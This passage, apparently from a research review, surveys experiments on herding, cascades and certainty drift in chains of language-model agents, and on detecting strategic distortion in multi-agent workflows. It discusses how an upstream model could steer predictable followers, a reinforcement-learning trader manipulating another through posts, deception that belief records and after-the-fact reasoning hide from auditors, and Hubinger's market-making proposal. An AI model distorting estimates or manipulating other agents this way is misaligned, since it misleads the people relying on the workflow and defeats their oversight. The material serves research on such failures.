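The effect of role order is better evidence than high agreement that later roles deferred to the first, because copies of one model often agree anyway. With Llama 3.1 70B, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on the order, and was lowest when the risk manager went first.

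The first role sees only the application. If later roles almost never depart from its decision, the chain's approval rate is nearly the same as the first role's own. The spread of 21.7 percentage points would then mean that some roles, deciding first, would disagree on at least a fifth of applications, and that later roles abandoned their own judgment in those cases. But Bajaj and colleagues also state, without giving figures, that the roles' approval rates are "much closer together" when each decides alone. For the large models, this is hard to reconcile with near-total agreement within the chain. Early decisions probably did persist through the chains, but how often is uncertain.

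*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) recorded what each model answered alone, a comparison missing from the loan experiment, before placing two weaker models and one stronger one in a debate. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round was final. When the two sides had started with different answers, the stronger model's answer prevailed less often if that model spoke last rather than first, and the debates were also less accurate. These results, across ten combinations of models, support an advantage for early answers, although each model spoke four times rather than taking a single turn in a chain.

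### Why the recall and loan chains differ

| | Recall chains | Loan chains |
|---|---|---|
| Source material that later models saw | All the official evidence | The whole application |
| Models in a chain | Three different models in six of the nine chains | One model in four roles |
| What each model decided | A stance on a seven-point scale | Approve or deny |
| Instruction | Treat the earlier judgment as reference only | Follow the role's priorities and rely on the application |

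Later models could reread the source material in both experiments, so access to evidence doesn't explain the difference. The form of the answer may explain part of it. Suppose the first model reports 0.80, every later model's own reading is 0.40, and each gives that reading a weight of one quarter. If the models pass on numbers, the next five estimates are 0.70, 0.625, 0.569, 0.527 and 0.495, so the sixth model is the first to fall below 0.50.

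If the models pass on only yes or no, the second model receives "yes", treats it as 0.80, arrives at 0.70 and also passes on "yes". The third model receives the same "yes" and repeats the calculation, as does every later model. Each model gives its own evidence as much weight as before, but rounding the answer removes the correction at every hand-off. As in the theory of cascades, a coarse message hides each model's private evidence.

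But the loan chains also passed on confidence and reasons, so later roles could have seen some of the doubt behind an approval. Two other differences probably contributed. All the loan chains used a single model, and the recall experiment found more copying between identical models. The recall prompt also encouraged independence, and behavioural instructions can matter. When Xu and colleagues prompted the stronger model to be less agreeable, it regained some of the influence it had lost by speaking last.

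The two results are also closer than they appear from the headline figures. Even in the recall chains, receivers passed on the inherited stance unchanged in 58% of the hand-offs where it differed from their own reading. An average shift can shrink steadily even when most models copy what they receive.

Gong and colleagues tested this on questions with a right answer, giving a receiver the same question and evidence with and without an upstream message. The message changed 11.1% of the answers the receiver got right without it, and up to 32% for one combination of model and task. In 94% of the harmful changes they checked, the receiver adopted the sender's wrong answer.

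The 11.1% figure understates the danger of a wrong message because it includes questions on which the sender was right. On a database task with GPT-4o mini in both positions, the sender was wrong on 92 questions. The receiver answered 17 of those correctly without the message, but got 11 of those 17 wrong when it saw the message. Telling receivers to prioritise evidence did not reduce the effect, and letting them answer before reading the message did not restore their use of the evidence when the sender was wrong.

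So a model that has evidence may not use it to correct an error. Newer models have this problem too, since these receivers included Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus. The models in the recall experiment are well behind the best models of late 2026. Hsu and colleagues chose them because their training data ended before the votes and so could not include the results. Their 32 cases also cover only one political topic in one language. The cases have no agreed right answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than accuracy.

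### Drift without a motive

An estimate can also change because models keep rewriting it, as a message changes in a game of telephone. Anyone who suspects strategic distortion needs to know how large this ordinary drift is. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studies it in repeated translations.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through 100 copies of Gemini 3 Flash, each told to share the important parts with the next. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and most losses came within the first 20 hand-offs. Place names always survived. Hedges, such as a councilman's warning that a budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one hand-off.

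A second experiment started from ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of certainty from 0 to 10, the versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hand-offs, they had all converged to about 4.4. Tentative claims became firmer and emphatic ones became weaker, although nothing in the instructions rewarded either change.

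The direction of the distortion depends on the text and the task. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase single sentences and asked another model whether the certainty had changed. They had checked this second model against human judgments. Most of the models they tested raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one rewrite and 40% after five. In sentences about scientific findings, most of the change came with the first rewrite.

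Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the medical sentences in one rewrite, close to Haiku's 29.1%. In the scientific tasks, an instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty.

A capable model loses much less information when it has to copy everything. In Zeng's experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash preserved at least 97.3% of the facts after six hand-offs in every message format, while the small Qwen model preserved 61% to 82%. The losses in the news experiment therefore came from the instruction to select what was important as well as from the number of hand-offs.

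When a hedge is lost, the next model can be much more likely to adopt a wrong answer. In the medical tests in *Agents Catching Agents* (2026), models adopted a wrong answer in 42% of cases when their peers asserted it confidently, but in only 14% when the peers hedged. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a hedge can be lost without anyone exaggerating, when a hand-off contains only a polished final answer and omits the weak evidence or unresolved choices behind it.

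A plan can lose its conditions in the same way. An example in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) begins with a finding that a company must not send a document because it lacks security approval. A later version still includes the missing approval, but as a formality to complete afterwards, so it no longer prevents the company from sending the document.

Hedges that are passed down the chain can also mislead. Bajaj and colleagues report that wording such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" led later risk managers to deny 23% more loans than neutral wording of the same data did. An upstream model could exploit this reaction, but the same words might equally be an honest description of a borderline case.

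### What a transcript leaves out

In the recall experiment, about 95% of the reasons the exposed models gave repeated none of the comments' claims, yet the stances given with those reasons still moved 0.147 towards recall. The reasons became more negative in tone in 28 of the 32 cases, and Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments influenced the models through tone rather than argument.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The judge, GPT-4.1, was told not to count claims that the official evidence already supported. If the comments led a model to pick the most damaging facts from that evidence, the judge would have recorded no restated claim, even though the comments had changed the argument. An auditor looking for borrowed claims would miss the influence in either case.

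Models may also write their reasoning after they have decided. Batra and colleagues made models answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during debate, this early answer already matched its later one 65.4% of the time. The figure was 22.3% when the model reconsidered questions without seeing its peers' messages. Llama (52.4% against 35.4%) and Gemma (48.5% against 12.6%) showed the same pattern. Many of the explanations therefore elaborated on a choice the model had effectively made while reading.

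Gong and colleagues had annotators examine 60 reasoning traces in which a message had overturned a correct answer. The annotators almost always agreed that the receiver had cited the relevant evidence but still followed the sender's wrong answer. Checking that a model consulted its evidence therefore doesn't ensure that it rejected a wrong answer.

An innocent-looking reason is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't strategically distorting the estimate. In the recall chains, Hsu and colleagues saw the comments' influence only when they ran the same models on the same cases without them.

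## Experiments: do language models herd?

Two experiments with long sequences of language models had opposite results. When models recommended songs, they followed popularity counts more closely than people do. When models traded an asset under the experiment's standard instructions, they never followed the crowd, even when doing so would have been profitable. The tasks differ in several ways, and other studies help show which differences matter.

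### Choosing songs in parallel worlds

The song experiment is modelled on the Music Lab, a 2006 study by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. People chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds" whose download counts all started at zero. In all but one world, they could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Where the counts were visible, success was more unequal, and different songs succeeded in different worlds.

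Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so no model could have seen them in training, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the count the next agent saw.

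Each model populated 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, with no counts
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, with counts shown and the titles in random order
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, with counts shown and the most recommended titles at the top

That makes 168,480 agents in all. A song's share of the recommendations in the independent world serves as its intrinsic appeal to that model.

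### Two measures of herding

Divergence measures how far a world with counts has moved from independent judgment. If song i gets a share pᵢ of the recommendations in that world and sᵢ in the independent one, the divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/sᵢ).

This is the relative entropy that gives a reviser's expected profit under the logarithmic market scoring rule, applied here to 48 songs instead of two outcomes.

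Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same songs and the same model, averaged over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds and all 48 songs. Under strong influence it averaged 0.0239 across the models, slightly more than the average share of 1/48, or 0.0208. Multiplying unpredictability by 24 gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to make two worlds match. This fraction was 57%, compared with about 7% for two equal halves of the independent world.

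The models' divergence averaged about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios may exaggerate the contrast with people, because divergence depends heavily on how unpopular a song was when choices were independent. Suppose a song takes 20% of the recommendations in a world with counts, and the other songs shrink in proportion. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.29 if the song's independent share was about 2.1% (1/48), but 0.74 if it was 0.2%. The models' independent choices were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's, so an unpopular song that became a hit could add more to their divergence.

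The gap between models and people is smaller when measured by unpredictability, which doesn't have this problem. Models that don't reason before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only modestly more so. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

Unlike the models, people listened to the songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and chose how many to try. They also favoured songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, which most of the models did not. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark. Comparisons between a model's own worlds are much cleaner, and they show that the counts increased divergence and unpredictability for all 13 models.

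### Early picks and later popularity

To see how much the first choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues correlated the first 30 agents' song recommendations with those of all later agents in the same world. The table shows this correlation and the one between a song's final share and its intrinsic appeal.

| | Weak influence: appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
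|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The early choices were a better predictor than intrinsic appeal for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the correlation was 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and 0.118 with intrinsic appeal.

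A high correlation with the first 30 does not by itself show herding. Thirty copies of one model tend to like the same songs as the next 690, whether or not they see any counts, while thirty people with varied tastes are a noisier sample. The gap between the two correlations is more informative. It is small for GPT-5, whose early and late agents largely agreed because both tracked the songs' appeal. It is very large for Gemma 3 4B, whose later agents reproduced whatever ranking the first ones happened to set.

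People's choices also drifted back towards the songs' appeal. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations or downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. The later half matched that ranking better in 15 of the 16 human worlds, and under weak influence the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. For the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. The models' choices might still have moved back towards the independent ranking in a longer run.

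### More capable models herded less

Under strong influence, the models that don't reason before answering diverged 3.2 times as far as the reasoning models. Hashemi and colleagues also compared divergence with a general index of model capability, on which Gemma 3 4B scored 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48. More capable models tended to diverge less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

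Thirteen models are too few to separate the effect of capability from the effects of reasoning, size or training method. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the differences, because GPT-5 nano is a reasoning model and still diverged more than some of the others. The trend suggests that the strongest models of late 2026, which weren't tested, would herd less on a task this simple. But even the less susceptible models in the experiment didn't reliably correct themselves.

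The main pattern held when the researchers changed the settings. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, slightly increased average divergence among the non-reasoning models. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced divergence for every model, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75. This second result makes sense if the counts matter most at the first stage, when an agent has only a title to judge a song by.

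### Trading without following the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found the opposite. The two Federal Reserve economists reran an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had conducted with 32 financial professionals in London. They replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

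An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders each get a private signal that is right 70% of the time, as in the ship-date chain. In each round, every trader states whether it would buy, sell or do nothing after a good signal, and what it would do after a bad one. A computer then picks one trader and carries out its decision, and everybody sees the trade. Asking about both signals makes cascades directly visible, because a trader that would buy regardless of its signal, or sell regardless of it, is ignoring its own evidence.

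The experiment has three versions, which differ in how the price responds to trades. In the first, the price reflects the information in every trade. After two purchases, it is 84.5. A trader with a good signal should then value the asset at 92.7 and buy, and one with a bad signal should value it at 70 and sell. Traders never have a reason to follow the crowd, because the price already includes the crowd's information. In the second, the price hardly moves, because the computer that sets it treats most trades as uninformative. In the third, the price stays at 50. Following the crowd can then be the best choice, for the same reason as in the yes-or-no chain.

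In the first version, models bought or sold regardless of their signals in 9.4% of decisions, compared with 19.0% for the professionals. In the second, the figures were 0% for the models and 12.0% for the professionals. The third version had no professionals, and the models' figure was again 0%. None of the 9.4% was herding, because the model traded against the crowd in every case.

### A simple rule behind the result

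Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one. By that definition, the models were rational in 61% to nearly 100% of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. But the definition does not take into account whether following the crowd would have earned more.

The models' explanations suggest that they often relied on their own signal alone. In about 63% of the explanations, the model valued the asset this way, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one round the price was 15.5, and a trader chose to buy even on a bad signal, reasoning that the asset was worth 30. But the price already reflected other traders' bad news, so another bad signal meant that the asset was worth about 7.

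This rule explains most of the results. When the price is close to 50, a trader that values the asset at 70 or 30 always buys on good news and sells on bad, which looks rational. When the price rises above 70 or falls below 30, the same trader goes against the crowd whatever its signal. So the models' apparent independence comes largely from failing to use the information in other traders' choices.

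Llama 3 is a partial exception. It rarely calculated a value from the signal alone, and in the fixed-price version two-thirds of its explanations mentioned earlier trades or the market trend. It still followed its own signal every time. An explanation that mentions the crowd is therefore weak evidence that the crowd affected the decision.

People show a milder form of this tendency, which was extreme in the trading models. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-study by Georg Weizsäcker, which found that participants in sequential experiments follow their own information more often than is best for them.

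### What it took to make the models herd

Hansen and Lee then added advice to the prompt. Whenever theory favoured following the crowd, they told the models that it was optimal to "follow the herd" and to buy, or sell, regardless of the signal. They describe this more generally as guiding the models towards profit-maximizing decisions.

| How the price moves | Herding was optimal | Models herded | Herding was optimal, with advice | Models herded, with advice |
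|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully with each trade | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slowly | 36.6% | 0% | 81.5% | 47.4% |
| Not at all | 38.4% | 0% | 50.9% | 48.4% |

Herding became optimal more often when the models received the advice, partly because traders that follow one another produce longer runs of identical trades. In the slow-price version, the average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the game's currency, so ignoring the crowd had been reducing the models' profits.

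The increase shows mainly that models can follow an instruction to herd, though some didn't follow it. Nova Pro never herded in the slow-price version, although the advice applied in 87.5% of its decisions. Hansen and Lee also told some models that they were professional traders trained to maximise profits, or rational agents who use all available information, but these models traded much like the others. Making the game's currency worthless, or worth a million pounds a unit, also changed little.

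### Why the answers differ

Under the standard trading instructions, the models didn't herd even when the price was fixed, so the moving price can't explain why they didn't herd. They also didn't herd when the slow-price version ran for 20 rounds instead of eight. The moving price is still the most obvious difference between the two experiments, since it removes the reason to herd and a popularity count doesn't.

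The age of the models doesn't explain the difference either. The trading study used older models, and in the song experiment the less capable models herded most. If that pattern carried over to trading, the older models should have herded a lot.

A better explanation is that the two kinds of agent had different information of their own. Each trader had a signal with a stated accuracy and was asked what it would do with each possible signal. The trading models failed to use good evidence from the crowd. An agent choosing songs had a list of titles and a persona, and there was no right answer. Following the counts is not clearly a mistake in that position, because popularity is reasonable evidence of what other people will like, and the agent was asked whether it would recommend each song to others. The counts may have been better evidence than the agent's own.

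*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) combines the two designs by giving models both a private signal and other agents' answers, all with stated accuracy. Nine models played a doctor, a lawyer and an investment analyst. In each role, they chose between two equally likely options using one private signal and the opinions of one to three advisers. The researchers estimated how much weight each source got in the model's stated confidence. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1.

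| Task and accuracy of each clue or adviser | Weight on own clue | Weight on an adviser | Chose own clue's answer when the evidence was balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical, 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment, 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models gave their own evidence more weight than an adviser's when their clues were as accurate as those in the trading game, but leaned towards the advisers when their clues were weak. This study included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 from the song experiment and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the trading game, so the contrast between songs and trading is not simply a difference between models.

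The evidence for a switch is weaker than the weights suggest. Each level of accuracy came with its own story, so the models may have been reacting to the topic, such as law or investment, instead of to an accuracy of 55% or 70%. Also, when clues are weak, a small exaggeration in stated confidence produces a large weight. In the legal task, the models' average confidence was 68% when the correct figure was 65%. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* interprets the extra weight on advisers as something like social pressure, but the models could have produced much of it by rounding their confidence upwards. They also gave human and AI advisers the same weight, which doesn't suggest that they were seeking approval.

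Models can follow others in financial decisions too. *Fin-Bias* (2026) had models rate investments based on analysts' reports. Including the analyst's own rating greatly increased the models' agreement with it, and average agreement exceeded 90% for many models. The models in this study were in a position closer to that of the song agents, because they had to interpret a long report and weren't told how accurate their own reading was. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, discusses this result alongside the Federal Reserve one and notes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

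### How much depends on the wording

Part of the difference may come from the prompts. Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the signals, which should have made no difference. Their main experiment used white for good news and blue for bad. When they used red for good news and green for bad, about a quarter of all decisions were backwards, with models selling on good news and buying on bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards. Llama 3 began to follow the crowd, and across the four models herding rose from zero to 22% in the fixed-price version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, traded much as before.

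In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity in newer models. They had eight models act out 30 classic social experiments and checked whether changing one condition moved the group's behaviour in the same direction as it had in people. Each model's score is the share of runs that moved the right way minus the share that moved the wrong way. GLM-5.3, the best of the eight, scored 0.453. When a single instruction about the agents' role was paraphrased, its score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593.

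The models did worst on experiments about networks, communication and collective intelligence, the category closest to herding. Their average score there was 0.011, so they moved the wrong way almost as often as the right way. They scored 0.596 when asked to predict the outcomes of the same experiments, so asking a model whether agents would herd is a poor substitute for running the agents.

These results make it risky to draw a general conclusion from either of the two main experiments, because each relied largely on one set of instructions. A decisive test would give the same models both tasks and vary how much private information each agent receives, while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

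### When agents pass on full beliefs

Cascade theory predicts that coarse messages hide evidence and that full probabilities preserve it. The song counts are coarse because a recommendation doesn't show how strongly an agent liked a song or whether it was following others. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues tested agents that share their full probabilities. Copies of gpt-oss-120b tried to identify a film from descriptive tags. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received a new private tag, updated its probabilities for three films and then revised them after seeing its neighbours' probabilities.

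In networks of 12 and 23 agents, beliefs converged on the correct film, even though some of the tags in the larger network were misleading. The beliefs also stayed close to the predictions of a standard formula that averages neighbours' beliefs. This fits the theory, but the agents kept receiving new evidence, which would help a group recover from early errors regardless of what its members passed on to each other. Both networks also had the same correct answer, *Pulp Fiction*.

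### Agents that read the same documents

Agents can act alike without seeing one another's choices. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song studied trading agents that retrieve documents before each decision. The agents saw the same cryptocurrency prices and couldn't communicate, and Song varied only the proportion of retrieved documents they shared. As that proportion went from none to all, the average correlation between two agents' trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. Their average profits didn't systematically improve.

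The agents reach similar decisions because they have similar evidence, so the remedy is to give them different documents. Song calls this similarity in decisions herding, although no agent is setting aside its own evidence to follow another.

### What changes with the size of the group

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test on a few agents may not predict how a large group will behave. In the paper's game, two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and the game continues until the whole group uses one word.

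The researchers used 11 pairs of words that often reveal bias. For every possible memory, they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either word in a pair. They then simulated groups from those probabilities, because running thousands of copies of a model would be slow.

For the pair "White" and "African", GPT-4o had no clear preference at the start. The table shows how often its groups settled on "African".

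| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one they average out, and a slight bias in how the model responds to its memories decides the outcome. The group can reverse the model's own preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

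These agents earned points for matching, so the game rewarded conformity. Large groups can still be unpredictable. In the song experiment, worlds of 720 agents with the same model and songs reached very different outcomes, probably because a running count preserves every early choice, whereas an agent that remembers five encounters soon forgets the early ones. A workflow that shows each model a running count may therefore stay sensitive to its first few answers, no matter how many models it adds.

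### A crowd that an earlier model could steer

Following the crowd is not evidence of strategic distortion. An agent that recommends a popular song may believe, based on the count, that people will like it, so its report would match its belief. Hashemi and colleagues didn't separately measure what agents believed after seeing the counts, and their prompts gave agents no reason to care what later agents recommended. The trading models had a stated payoff, but changing it hardly affected their behaviour. Each model also traded only once, so it couldn't profit from a later trade.

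However, an earlier model can exploit followers whose behavior is predictable. In the recall chains, part of a distortion disappeared at each hand-off, but with a visible count, an early push can grow because each recommendation it attracts makes the next more likely. A model trying to make a particular song succeed among the Gemma agents would do best to promote it within the first 30 turns. The trading models would be harder to mislead this way, since they mostly ignored what earlier trades revealed. But they also followed a predictable rule, so a trader who pushed the price well above 70 could expect many of them to sell, even those with good news.

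*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a trading program, trained by reinforcement learning, controlled what a language model posted on a simulated social feed. A second trader bought and sold according to the sentiment on that feed. The first trader learned to manipulate the second through the posts and raised its own profit by about 50%.

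## Workflow designs in use and proposed

Amazon and Microsoft offer tools that let developers specify which AI agents take part in a workflow, what order they run in and which agents report to which. These choices determine how many turns each model gets and what it reads, so in theory they affect whether a model could gain by distorting an estimate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five common arrangements on one forecasting task.

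### A forecasting pipeline and its alternatives

The task was to forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.6 played every role, and all the questions resolved at least 30 days after its training cutoff. The agents could look up a question's details and recent market prices but could not search the web.

| Design | Who sees what | Who gets another turn |
|---|---|---|
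| Independent ensemble | Three agents answer without seeing one another's work, and a program averages their forecasts. | Nobody |
| Sequential pipeline | A research stage, an analysis stage and a forecasting stage each read the previous stage's output. | Nobody |
| Debate | Three agents read one another's answers. | Everyone, for two rounds |
| Planner and specialists | A planner sends parts of the question to three specialists and combines their answers. | The planner |
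| Consensus | Three agents revise until their forecasts are within 0.05 of one another. | Everyone, for up to three rounds |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov scored each design's final forecast and did not reward agents for their individual contributions. The pipeline was a straight chain with one turn per stage. The planner had a second turn, like Alice in the two-coin market, but it had no private evidence to withhold and no reward for improving the estimate. The experiment therefore compared the designs' accuracy and cost but did not test for strategic distortion.

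To see how the designs fail, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov split the Brier penalty into three parts:

penalty = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that consensus would have very low resolution, because forcing agents to agree removes the differences between them. They also predicted that the pipeline would depend heavily on its first stage.

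Three of their five predictions held. Only consensus looked clearly different from the other designs, but no difference between two designs remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They had calculated that they would need about 350 questions per design to detect a score difference of 0.02. The difference in token use was much clearer, with the pipeline using about 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent ensemble.

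Systems for writing software use similar arrangements. In MetaGPT, models acting as product manager, architect and engineer pass documents from one to the next. In ChatDev, one model writes code, another reviews it, and the first model gets a second turn to revise it.

### What execution logs show

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more than 1,600 logs of what each agent wrote and did in seven multi-agent systems. They read 150 logs closely and identified 14 types of failure, then used a language model to label the larger set. The types fall into three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 79% of the failures came from specification or coordination problems rather than the limits of the underlying model.

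One of the 14 types is "information withholding". In an example from Cemri and colleagues, an agent that operated a phone app had information about the required username format but didn't send it to the supervising agent, which didn't request it, and the login failed. Nothing in the example suggests that the agent gained by withholding the information, so this doesn't appear to be strategic distortion.

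Later studies give more reasons for caution about such labels. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of failures to its own agents and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps, which is one of the listed failures, in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. In these runs, repetition may just have been part of exploring a problem. *MASLab* (2025) examined the AgentVerse system running on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On two of three benchmarks, more than half of the failures were formatting errors that left the system with no final answer, so missing information can have a purely mechanical cause.

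A second language model also cannot reliably identify the cause of a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that most failures produced no error message, and that models judging the same material disagreed about what had gone wrong.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) surveys newer tools that try to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The developers of one such tool, AgenTracer, trained it on logs they had labelled by replaying runs with changes and by planting faults. A replay of the ship-date chain could show that the second model's report caused the wrong forecast, but not whether that model had lied about the test results or misread them.

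An ordinary log lacks the evidence that the three-part test requires. It records what a model reported but includes no separate measure of what the model believed. The payoff never changes, so the log can't show whether a different payoff would have changed the report. The later models also respond only once, so there is no comparison run in which they ignored the report. A model's written reasoning may mention a motive, but Tran and Yu's results show that this doesn't prove the model acted on it. To get the missing evidence, an experimenter could restart the workflow from the same point with a different payoff and ask a separate copy of the model for its own estimate.

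### Recording why an estimate changed

Li and colleagues propose making part of this evidence available while a workflow runs. In their design, agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs, meaning commitments that rest on evidence and guide later actions. For each revision, the system should be able to show what changed, what evidence supported the change and how reliable the source was. A filter then limits or rejects revisions that are weakly supported and show signs of manipulation. In one of their examples, an assistant encourages a risky investment by telling the user that visionary leaders accept such risks.

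In the ship-date chain, this record would show that the exaggerated estimate of 0.95 rested on only two signals, too few to support it. It would also help prevent double counting, because three reports that cite the same supplier's email would appear as one source.

The record is less useful for finding a motive. Li and colleagues describe a player on the secret wolf team in the game Werewolf who accuses another wolf. The accusation is true and the player believes it, so comparing the player's belief with its report would reveal no discrepancy. The player makes the accusation to win the villagers' trust and use it against them later. A model could also record an innocent reason for a strategic revision. The debates studied by Batra and colleagues suggest that even an honest model may record a reason it made up after deciding.

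### Rewarding a model for changing the judge's mind

Other proposals try to reward honesty. A market scoring rule does this for a model with one turn, but only if somebody eventually observes the outcome. For many plans and assessments, nobody ever does. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed using a human judge's final opinion in place of the outcome.

1. One model, the predictor, estimates what the judge will think at the end.
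2. A second model, the challenger, writes an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The predictor revises its estimate, and the steps repeat until the estimate stops changing.

Training rewards the predictor for matching the judge's final opinion and the challenger for how far its argument moves the prediction. Suppose the predictor predicts 0.60, but some argument would lower the judge's opinion to 0.30. The challenger is rewarded for making that argument, so the predictor would have earned a higher reward by predicting 0.30 from the start. Once the prediction is stable, the challenger can't find any single argument that would move it much. The developer then discards the challenger and uses the predictor to answer questions.

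The scheme needs a challenger that optimises only for the current round. Suppose the challenger has three favourable and three unfavourable ship-date signals, which cancel out, and the predictor follows the evidence shown so far. Such a challenger shows all three favourable signals first, moving the estimate from 0.50 to 0.927. In the next round it shows the three unfavourable ones, moving the estimate back to 0.50. After two rounds, all the evidence has been shown and the estimate has moved by a total of 0.85.

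A challenger that maximised its reward over all rounds would alternate between favourable and unfavourable signals, starting with a favourable one. The estimate would move back and forth between 0.50 and 0.70 for six rounds, a total movement of 1.20. If the procedure stopped after two rounds, four of the six signals would still be hidden. The challenger has the same incentive to withhold evidence as Alice, who waits when her evidence becomes more valuable later.

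Katja Grace had made a similar proposal, which paid a possible liar for changing the listener's mind. Hubinger notes that Paul Christiano rejected it because a liar who plans ahead would reveal the truth in tiny pieces, collecting payment for each. Hubinger regards the need for short-sightedness as an advantage, because checking that a model doesn't plan across steps at all should be easier than checking how far ahead it plans. The predictor has to be short-sighted too, because its own predictions can influence where the discussion ends up.

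A stable prediction can still be wrong if the judge finds a false argument more convincing than the true reply. To make lying harder, Hubinger suggests saving a copy of the challenger each time it makes an argument. In a later round, the challenger can question that copy or inspect its internal workings, and earn a reward for exposing a lie. This works only for lies that the later challenger can detect and explain to the judge.

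### How market making performed

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version with 16 models. One copy of a model gave a judgment, its reasons and a probability. A second copy argued for whatever would move that probability furthest, and the first copy then revised its answer. The exchange stopped after ten judgments or when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

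The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first judgment and the last. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday dilemmas, and the two ETHICS tests cover moral common sense and justice.

| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS: common sense | ETHICS: justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five OpenAI models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
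| Seven Qwen3 models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Four Llama models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

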